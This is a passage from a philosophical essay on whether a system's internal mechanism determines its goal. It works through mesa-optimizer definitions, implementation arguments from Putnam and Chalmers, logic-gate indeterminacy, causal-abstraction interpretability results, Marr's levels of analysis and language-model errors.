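Code can also expose a fault that behaviour hides. The robot with crossed wires tries to reach the kitchen but ends up in the study, so it behaves like a working robot that seeks the study. Suppose both robots choose actions by predicting which room they will reach, and represent a predicted room the same way as a room their sensors detect. The faulty robot predicts the kitchen and then detects the study, while the working robot predicts the study and detects it. An observer who could see these internal states could tell the robots apart.

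A traditional chess engine looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach, typically counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Suppose the code values a bishop at 5 instead. The engine won't trade a bishop for a knight and a pawn, though it normally would. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the extra points belong to the engine's objective because they are part of the criterion the search uses, but a programmer who wanted an engine that wins would call them a mistake.

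The code also shows when the engine counts pieces, which is a further clue to its goal. If it counts them only in unfinished positions, as an estimate of who will win, and scores finished games solely by their result, it will give up both bishops for a checkmate it has found. If bishops also add points to finished games, the engine is more like the chess programs that one commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagined, whose goals include keeping their bishops as well as winning. Treating scores for finished games as goals and other scores as estimates is reasonable, but it is another bridging rule, and it works because chess games have a clear end, which many tasks lack.

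The original corridor network has nothing that predicts or compares outcomes. An engineer could rewrite it to score "right" 1 and "left" 0 and pick the higher. Under a literal reading of the definition, the rewritten network would be searching through possible outputs. But those scores would only restate the network's policy, so the definition would have allowed a degenerate attribution. Hubinger and colleagues do not count ordinary image classifiers as optimizers, although these usually score each possible answer too. The definition therefore seems to need a distinction between scoring an action and scoring its consequences, and a trained network may not divide cleanly into parts that do one or the other.

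Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. A chatbot that runs a chess search to answer a question contains an explicit objective, winning the game, but may not be trying to win a game. A network that has learned thousands of rules of thumb could pursue a goal flexibly without comparing outcomes.

When a network does search, it can be hard to tell what its objective refers to. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and the two objectives agree throughout training. A separate scoring step could help if a researcher could tell whether the scores depend on colour or shape. TreeQN, a network designed to plan, searches over predicted states in a learned internal code, so it scores unlabelled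 lists of numbers. A researcher has to work out what those numbers represent, and it is a further question whether the wiring determines which function a circuit computes.

### The same behaviour from a table

Search matters to the argument only if it matters how a system produces its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that it does, at least for intelligence. He held that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one might behave intelligently because they process information differently.

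Block imagined a machine with a table of every one-hour conversation in which its side sounds like a sensible person. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and gives the next reply. The table would be impossibly large, since even 1,000 possible remarks from the other speaker at each of ten turns would produce 10³⁰ conversations. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own because it only looks up replies.

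A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the evidence for this is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

The same comparison works for goals. Someone could run a chess engine on every possible position and record its moves in a table. The table would play exactly as the engine did, but without predicting or scoring anything. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, only the engine has an objective. If being predictable from the intentional stance is enough, as Dennett held, both have one. A full description of the mechanism distinguishes the engine from the table, but it does not show which account of goals is right.

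### Internal states as beliefs

Some systems seem to pursue something without containing a search. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a more general condition for reading a machine's internal states as beliefs. An observer chooses an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about something outside the machine. The observer also chooses a model of how that outside thing produces the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the probabilities assigned to the new state are the ones Bayes' rule gives.

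One of their examples is a machine that receives a series of heads and tails and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is in use. Suppose one coin lands heads two thirds of the time and the other one third, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each extra head doubles the odds for the first coin, so a stored value of 3 means odds of 8 to 1, or 89% confidence. If the coins instead land heads three quarters and one quarter of the time, each extra head triples the odds, and the same stored value means 96% confidence. Both interpretations are consistent for every possible series of inputs.

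Consistency excludes some interpretations. For example, no observer could consistently say that this machine becomes less confident in the first coin as it receives more heads. Some machines allow only trivial interpretations, including any finite machine that could move from any state to any other on any input. Whether an interpretation is consistent is therefore an empirical question about the machine. But when several consistent interpretations are not equivalent, as with the coins, nobody can choose between them by studying the machine's internal dynamics alone. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine could be used to choose between them, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for.

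*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the method to goals. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, an agent must act without seeing the full state of its surroundings. An observer may treat a machine as an agent solving a POMDP if the machine's states work as consistent beliefs and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some reward function.

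In the worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the machine's confidence that a two-valued hidden variable has a particular value. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise. The interpretation includes rewards of 4, −4, 0 and −3, but these numbers appear nowhere in the machine, which never observes a reward.

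This approach gives no special weight to a stored table of scores. The corridor program gives a score of 1 only to the blue door, but its actions are also optimal for the goal of avoiding the red door, so Biehl and Virgo's condition on actions would not distinguish that goal from reaching the blue door. Anyone who thinks the table settles which goal the program has is also assuming that a goal must be something the machine itself represents and uses.

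Goals are also less constrained than beliefs in a later version of the theory. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, considers systems that keep something within acceptable limits. The observer chooses a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The paper proves that a system can stay within the good set indefinitely exactly when an observer can interpret the system as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. Only the beliefs have to pass a consistency test. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 21°C also keeps it between 19°C and 25°C, and between 10°C and 30°C, so all three ranges qualify as its goal.

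The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They hold that the patterns in a system that make an interpretation possible are real, but that the observer chooses the system's boundary, its goal and how it pursues that goal. They suggest that researchers might reduce the observer's role by measuring how good each choice is or, for living things, by prioritizing the goal of staying alive.

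## Whether a mechanism fixes which computation it performs

Reading a goal from a program's score table requires knowing that the program has such a table. Source code makes the table easy to identify, because programmers name their variables. An unlabelled circuit or a trained network has only voltages or activations, so someone has to decide that certain values are scores and that a certain operation picks the highest. Philosophers have long disputed whether physical facts settle such questions.

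### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one exposed to outside influences such as light and gravity. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument using the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, going through A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven steps. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam groups all the states the rock passes through in the first minute as s1, and does the same for each later minute up to s7. He then defines state *a* as "s1, s3,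 s5 or s7" and state *b* as "s2, s4 or s6". The rock alternates between *a* and *b* as the automaton alternates between A and B. With other groupings, the same rock would match any other automaton that takes no inputs.

John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him, which he said implemented the word processor WordStar under a suitable interpretation.

If these arguments succeeded, a rock could also implement a run of the corridor program that compares routes and picks the one to the blue door. Finding a search inside a network would then be no evidence about its goal, because everything would contain that search.

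### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies that a system implements an automaton only if it would also make the right transitions in circumstances that never arise. The rock fails this test in two ways. If a cloud had passed over it at 12:03, it might have entered a physical state that belongs to neither group. And if the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to C, because C did not occur during those seven minutes.

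This requirement is easier to meet than it seems. Suppose a system contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states regardless of its surroundings, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. An observer can match the states the clock goes through when the dial is at 1 to the run that actually occurs, and those it goes through when the dial is at 2 to a run that would start from C. Every transition is then correct, including those that never happen.

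Automata with inputs are harder to match to a physical system, because the next state also depends on the input. But a system that records all its inputs is in a different state after every possible series of them, so an observer can match each of its states to the state the automaton would be in after the same inputs. Chalmers describes a machine that outputs 0 whatever it receives. If it had a dial and recorded its inputs, it would count as implementing a machine that checks whether each input is a prime number and then outputs 0 either way.

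Chalmers's solution is to describe a computation's states as combinations of parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the right transition must follow from every combination. The same trick would meet these conditions only if each part recorded the state of every part at every earlier step. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps, which is more than any rock or wall can hold. Chalmers accepts that an imaginary system of that size would still meet his definition, and thinks the definition needs another condition to exclude it.

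Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, the series of states the automaton actually goes through. A trace is not much help in attributing goals. The corridor program is a search because it would choose a different route if the blue door were somewhere else, and a trace of one run doesn't show whether it would.

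Chalmers's account therefore avoids the conclusion that every object runs every program. It still allows one system to implement several computations at once, as a computer does when it runs two programs. He sees no problem in this, but if two of those computations correspond to different goals, the mechanism alone does not fix which goal the system pursues.

### One gate, two truth tables

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electrical gate with two inputs and one output. Each voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To use the device as a logic gate, an engineer has to decide which voltage range stands for 1 (true) and which for 0 (false).

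| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high as 1 (AND) | With low as 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high counts as 1, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. If low counts as 1, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, which is OR. Unlike Putnam's groupings, both labellings are simple, and both are correct for every input the gate could receive. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes.

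Some functions avoid this problem because they stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped. NOT, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, is one example. Such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Only one in 65,536 of the possible functions of five binary inputs has this property, so making a circuit larger does not remove the problem.

Two labellings can also disagree about which computation a mechanism performs without swapping 0 and 1. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, imagines a gate that emits 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. The gate computes AND if 1 means "above 5 volts" and OR if 1 means "above 2.5 volts". He also describes a gate that computes AND under either threshold. A chain that alternates the two kinds computes AND four times in a row under one threshold, and AND,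 OR, AND, OR under the other. He argues that engineers could build circuits of any complexity this way while meeting Chalmers's conditions.

The problem also arises in analog devices. Fresco and colleagues describe a box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages. Given 1 volt and 2 volts, it produces 3 volts. If the voltages stand for ordinary numbers, the box has added 1 and 2, but if they stand for base-ten logarithms, it has multiplied 10 by 100 to get 1,000.

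### Turning "maximise" into "minimise"

AND returns the smaller of its two input digits, and OR returns the larger. The gate in the table therefore outputs the minimum under one labelling and the maximum under the other.

A circuit that makes choices can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the robot in the two-room flat has a circuit that receives one voltage for the kitchen and one for the study, and sends the robot to the room with the higher voltage. The same internal wiring maximises warmth if a higher voltage stands for a warmer room, and minimises warmth if it stands for a colder one.

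The ambiguity affects the goal only because the voltages stand for something outside the circuit. If they were just scores, the robot would seek the same room under either label, as with the corridor program's reversed scores.

The sensors seem to settle which objective the robot pursues. If each room has a thermometer whose voltage rises with temperature, the robot goes to the warmer room. If an engineer installs thermometers whose voltage falls with temperature, the same circuit sends the robot to the colder room. So a description of the circuit that leaves out the thermometers isn't enough to determine which room the robot will go to.

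Philosophers disagree about why such connections matter. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes a gate that receives signals from touch sensors on the left and right of a robotic arm's gripping surface and controls the arm with its output. With the sensors and arm connected in one way, the arm moves if either side is touched, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. Connected in another way, the same gate makes the arm move only if both sides are touched, and we explain this by saying that it computes AND. Shagrir thinks the difference is best explained by what the voltages represent, since a high voltage means contact in the first case and a low voltage means contact in the second. Frances Egan, whose theory he was criticising, replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts about how the device responds to different voltages are enough to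 explain the difference, without mentioning representation.

Egan's view is better suited to reading goals from a mechanism, since a full causal description could include the sensors and the arm. But even that description can fit more than one goal. If the arm moves when either side is touched, it stays still only when neither is. Its movement can be described as an OR of contacts and its stillness as an AND of absences, so someone could say that the device is for moving on contact or that it is for resting when nothing is there. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, propose that, where necessary, the system's function in its wider environment should decide which computation it performs. This again relies on facts beyond the mechanism.

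Sensors also do not rule out the reversed pairs of planner and reward, such as a robot that prefers the cold but always picks the wrong room.

### Plus, quus and malfunction

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke invented a function called "quus". It gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both functions. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant plus, so that the right answer to 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5.

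If we know a calculator's mechanism, we can work out that it would show 125 for 68 + 57, so it is not following quus. That settles part of the puzzle, but Kripke pointed out that real machines are finite and can break down. A calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1. It may be computing addition and running out of digits, or correctly computing a function whose value there is "error". If a worn contact makes it show 5 for 68 + 57, it is either a broken adding machine or a working quus machine. From the mechanism we can tell why the 5 appears, but not whether it is a mistake. Kripke held that this depends on what the designer intended.

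*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a similar case for neural networks. A network is given two pairs of pictures and must report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. Suppose it compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results, but it always treats two particular, different pictures as the same. An algorithm with an exception for those two pictures describes the network perfectly, and on that description the network never makes a mistake. The algorithm without the exception describes the network less accurately but is simpler. It may also explain the network better if the rest of the system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it.

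The same choice arises for goals, as with the thermostat that always settles at 22°C with its dial at 20.

### How many readings fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then counted the interpretations that fit the trained network. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another way is to check separately for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and accept either.

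They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to treat every neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations and its inputs from earlier neurons. They found 45,543 in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a candidate, they copied the neurons' activations from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

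In these experiments, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. McCarthy compares interpretation with solving a cryptogram, where a longer message allows fewer readings. These results suggest that the useful counterpart of a longer message is a more demanding set of tasks rather than a bigger network.

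The network computes XOR under all these readings, and many of them differ only in where they place the steps. The differences matter for goals if having a goal requires a certain kind of process. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, for example, a network has an objective only if it searches through options. If one reading of the network included a search and an equally good one did not, the definition would not settle whether the network has an objective.

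### Matching any algorithm to any network

The copying test is part of a wider approach called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. This applies Chalmers's counterfactual requirement to networks, where researchers can make the changes.

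A variable need not correspond to particular neurons, because networks often spread information over many of them. Researchers therefore allow the map to recombine a layer's activations before dividing them into variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it may recombine them in any reversible way, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

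- The possible inputs can form a list, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The second assumption serves much the same purpose as the record of inputs in Chalmers's example. If a layer's activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them and calculate whatever value the algorithm needs.

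Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models. Each sentence introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stopped just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the correct next word was "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible enough map, a model with 410 million weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start, when its weights were random. The model only began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The matches from before that point are even more troubling, because the theorem does not cover networks that fail the task and the map must have supplied much of the solution.

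### Restricting the map

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which combine activations by weighted sums. A common argument for this restriction is that later parts of a network can easily use information stored in a linear form. In the language-model experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy. Geiger and colleagues report that for a network trained on the task with two pairs, a rotation of a layer's activations was enough to reveal the expected algorithm.

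But the restriction rests partly on an assumption about how networks store information, and some small networks store sequences of symbols in a form that no linear map can separate. The restriction also affects what researchers find. In a small network trained on a version of the same task, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible maps worked almost perfectly in all three. They were inclined to trust the linear results but could not justify this formally.

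Another reply is to judge a map by whether it works on new cases. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues accept even unrestricted maps as showing that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use such a map to control the network. But they hold that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. For instance, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

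This is a reasonable way to reject the claim that a random network contains the corridor search, since the map would probably need rebuilding for each new corridor. It helps less when several readings carry over to new cases. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would provide a unique explanation, because a circuit with one more neuron is not obviously wrong.

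Neither restriction removes the ambiguity of the AND/OR gate, because reversing the sign of an activation is a linear change and a reversed label works as well on new inputs as the original. Méloux and colleagues did not count such reversals because they considered them trivial. For a goal, however, the sign may matter most. If some combination of activations varies with danger, a researcher cannot tell from that layer alone whether higher values mean more danger or less. They have to trace which inputs raise the value and what the network does in response.

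## Whether an objective belongs to Marr's computational level

Tracing causes through a network can show which function it computes without showing what the function is for. In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) placed both questions at one level of explanation, the *computational level*. He described a formula for finding sharp changes of brightness in an image, a piece of retina that roughly follows it, and a silicon chip that does the same, and held that the three are alike at this level, the most general one. He summarised the level as covering "the goal of the computation" and why that goal is appropriate. If a network's objective belongs at this level, we need to know whether the lower levels entail it.

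### The cash register

Marr's main example is a supermarket cash register. What it does is add. Addition turns a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 into one number, 7, however anyone writes the numbers down and whatever machine combines them. Why the register adds, when it could multiply, depends on what shoppers expect of a bill. Marr gives four rules:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something.
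- The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

According to Marr, these rules define addition, so they explain why a register should add. Both the function and the reasons for it belong to the computational level. The *algorithmic level* covers how the register represents numbers and adds them, for example by using decimal digits and carrying from right to left. The *implementation level* covers the hardware. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register's circuits.

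The third rule requires more than associativity, the property Marr equates it with, which makes (3 + 4) + 5 equal 3 + (4 + 5). Another operation, which cubes both prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root, also has all four of the algebraic properties he lists. It would charge about £4.50 for a £3 item and a £4 item together. This is wrong for a shop because someone who buys the two items separately pays £7. Inspecting the register would not reveal this fact about money.

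Marr held that the three levels are only loosely connected, and that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone. Aerodynamics explains why feathers have the structure they do. Similarly, a complete wiring diagram of the cash register would show that it adds, given a way of reading its digits, but not that it is used to total shoppers' purchases. The same machine could add up votes at a polling station, where there are no purchases or refunds.

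### What the level includes

Philosophers and scientists have read Marr's brief remarks in several ways. On the simplest reading, a full mechanism entails the objective. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, equates the computational level with the mapping from inputs to outputs and calls this mapping the system's goal. A mechanism fixes that mapping, so it would fix the goal. But on this reading the corridor agent's goal becomes moving right on every square, which is a degenerate attribution.

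Frances Egan also reads the computational level as mathematical, but she expects the mathematics to explain more. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (Egan, 2017) discusses the brain circuit that holds the eyes still between movements. People can keep their eyes in one position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. The circuit probably makes this possible by accumulating signals about the eyes' velocity into a record of their position, an operation mathematicians call integration. Describing the circuit as an integrator connects it to a well-understood function and lets us predict how it will respond to untested inputs.

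The description deliberately leaves out the system's surroundings. A water meter that turns a rate of flow into a volume is an integrator too. Egan therefore says that a theorist must add facts about the normal environment to explain how computing the function helps the organism see or move. So even if the algorithm and hardware entailed the function, they would not entail the objective.

The physical facts about a mechanism entail the function it computes only if someone has mapped its physical states to numbers. More than one mapping may work, as with a gate that computes AND under one mapping and OR under another. Shagrir argues that Egan cannot avoid this problem by leaving the mapping out of the theory, because the theory would then lose the mathematical function too. Egan holds, much as Kripke did about broken calculators, that a physical description never justifies calling what a system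 does "correct" or "mistaken". Objectives raise the same difficulty, because a system that pursues an objective must be able to fail at it.

Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, think Egan captures Marr's "what" but neglects his "why". They illustrate the difference with the way the brain matches the images from the two eyes to judge depth. Four dots in the left eye's view and four in the right allow 16 pairs, of which only 4 are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a matching in which each dot has at most one partner and the shift in position between the two images varies smoothly almost everywhere.

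The circuits can explain how the brain finds such a matching, but not why the matching is usually right. It is usually right because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and because most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In a world of spiky objects, a brain with the same circuits could still look for smooth matchings and pair the wrong dots.

On this reading, half of the computational level consists of facts about the outside world, so the algorithm and hardware cannot entail it. Adding those facts to the description would show that the function suits the task of matching, but only if a researcher had already chosen matching as the task. Shagrir and Bechtel say that the brain's computation in the spiky world would lead, if anything, to something other than matching dots, which counts against saying that the brain is trying to match them and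 failing. They also accept that scientists often discover a task by experiment and then revise it. For example, geneticists set out to explain how genes produce an organism's visible traits, but came to describe genes as producing enzymes instead.

### Optimal for what

A more ambitious reading treats the computational level as a claim about the best solution to a problem. In *rational analysis*, a method associated with the psychologist John Anderson, a researcher specifies a task and an environment, calculates the best way to perform the task, and predicts that the mind will come close to it. Much of this work uses Bayes' rule. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, note that Marr wanted to know which function a system actually computes, whereas the Bayesians look for the function it should compute and assume that the real system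 approximates it.

No account of a system's algorithm and hardware entails this kind of "should". Such an account would show what the system does, including its errors, but the researcher would still need a task to judge them against before calling them errors.

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis object that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal after the fact. If a Bayesian model's predictions fail, the researcher can change its prior probabilities, its assumptions about how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, or its utility function.

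One of their medical examples shows how different the objectives behind the same behaviour can be. A blood test detects 99.5% of lung cancers and gives a false alarm for 1% of people without the disease. If 0.5% of similar patients have cancer, a positive result means a 33% chance of cancer. If a third of them have it, the chance is 98%. Suppose a surgeon operates after every positive result. A surgeon who believes the 33% figure is acting optimally if missing a cancer is more than twice as bad as operating needlessly. One who believes the 98% figure is acting optimally even if a needless operation is over forty times as bad as a missed cancer. Depending on the surgeon's beliefs, always operating after a positive result is therefore consistent with giving more weight to either kind of error.

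Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a related attack in 2011 on what they called Bayesian fundamentalism, arguing among other things that its models neglect the environment. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody holds this position. They said that Bayesian researchers attend closely to the structure of the environment, to behavioural data and to algorithms, and compare several models with one another. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, argued that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed what the models are for and had not tested the approach against specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that it is not always clear what explaining behaviour by its purpose adds to the observation that people perform nearly optimally.

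The Bayesians' reply seems stronger for beliefs than for objectives. A researcher can look up how common lung cancer is and assume that the surgeon knows it, which removes much of the freedom in choosing the prior. But the researcher can't look up how bad surgeons think a needless operation is. Bowers and Davis point out that researchers usually know neither which variables affect utility nor how. A researcher who has fixed the surgeon's beliefs can learn something about the surgeon's values from choices, but only by assuming that the surgeon chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed how much a researcher loses by giving up that assumption.

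Shagrir and Bechtel avoid some of this trouble because their "why" does not require an optimal solution. A rule of thumb can suit its surroundings well enough to explain why a system uses it, but the explanation still requires knowing what the rule is for.

### A processor with nothing hidden

If a mechanism's function is not obvious from the mechanism itself, complete data about it may be less useful than it sounds. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as electronic switches. Their simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated starting up three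 games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal, and applied standard neuroscience methods.

They disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist studies the effects of brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped every game. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add binary digits, and have no special connection with any game, though a careless observer might have concluded that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

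Other methods misled in similar ways. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed directly helped set that brightness. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, some matched its clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they reveal little about how it processes information.

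This is good evidence that unlimited data and popular methods are not enough to understand a system, but not that the mechanism leaves the function open, because electrical engineering students learn how such processors work, and Jonas and Kording used that knowledge to evaluate the results. They also acknowledge that processors differ greatly from brains, and that disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

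The games also show that a function can lie in the program in memory rather than in the chip, which has the same transistors whichever game it runs. Someone could understand every circuit and know that the chip fetches and carries out instructions without knowing whether the player is supposed to shoot aliens.

### Three tasks for one language model

A language model also does many jobs with one set of weights. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to such models and put the training objective at the computational level. For most of training, the objective is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. They consider it a firm starting point for explaining behaviour that is otherwise hard to interpret, because developers wrote the objective down themselves.

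The approach has led to successful predictions. One is that a system that predicts text should do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where this should not matter. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29. Presumably this is because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable series of words.

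But developers usually train a model further after this stage, rewarding answers that graders or automatic checks score highly, and users then ask it for specific things. Each stage suggests a different task, and the same answer can be correct for one task and wrong for another.

| Candidate task | What counts as success | Answering "30" for a list of 29 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Giving a high probability to the text that really follows | Can be the best available guess |
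| Earn reward in later training | A high score from the grader | A failure only if the grader marks it down |
| Do what the user asks | The right number | A failure |

The first verdict can hold even though accurate text would say 29. Suppose the model's count leaves 29 and 30 equally likely, and 30 is five times as common in such texts. By Bayes' rule, 30 then has a probability of 83%, so the model would be predicting well by favouring 30, despite its poor count. Someone who takes counting as the task would describe the same computation as a bias towards round numbers.

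Tests of coherence have the same ambiguity. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add to 1, but Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgements systematically break this and similar rules, much as people's do. These are errors if the task is to give sound probabilities, but some may be successes if the task is to continue text as people would write it. Ku and colleagues also warn that a failure may come from the wording of a question rather than a lack of underlying ability.

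Their success in predicting errors shows that next-token prediction shaped GPT-4, but not that the finished model pursues prediction. Ku and colleagues compare the training objective with the evolutionary pressures that shape an organism, and an animal that evolution shaped for reproduction may spend its day looking for food. *From cacophony to hierarchy* would place the goal in the finished model's input-output mapping, but on that view "30" is the output for this input, so it could not be a mistake. The two works would identify different goals at the same level of Marr's scheme. *From cacophony to hierarchy* also places the relation between an organism and its environment at the implementation level, whereas Shagrir and Bechtel make it half of the computational level.

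Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, offer a general account of such disagreements. They argue that an observer can attribute a goal only relative to a *frame*, a set of prior choices about where the system ends, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They suggest that frames might connect a system's physical parts with more abstract claims about it, such as whether it has agency. The choice of boundary matters a great deal for a language model, because a user's request is only one input among billions if the system is the weights alone, but is part of what the observer is trying to interpret if the system also includes the conversation, as Goldstein and Lederman propose.

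Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that an observer has to choose one. They don't settle which principles should guide that choice, though they mention predictive power as a possibility. By that standard, neither task is clearly better in the letter-counting case. Treating the model as trying to count predicts that its answers will be numbers, and close to the right one. Treating it as predicting text explains why it does so much better with 30 letters than with 29.

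## Choosing the objective that gives the shortest description

Predictive power can be measured exactly by the number of bits someone needs to record what a system does. An observer who can predict the system's choices needs fewer bits, because likely events can have shorter codes. Dennett counted a pattern as real if it shortens the record in this way, and several researchers have turned this idea into methods for attributing goals. Among the attributions that fit a system, these researchers prefer the one that gives the shortest total description, or the best predictions.

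### A hundred choices in bits

Suppose a mouse turns left or right at each of 100 junctions, and each junction has cheese on one randomly chosen side. A sender wants to report which way the mouse went each time, and the receiver already knows where the cheese was. Without any theory about the mouse, each choice takes one bit, so the report takes 100 bits.

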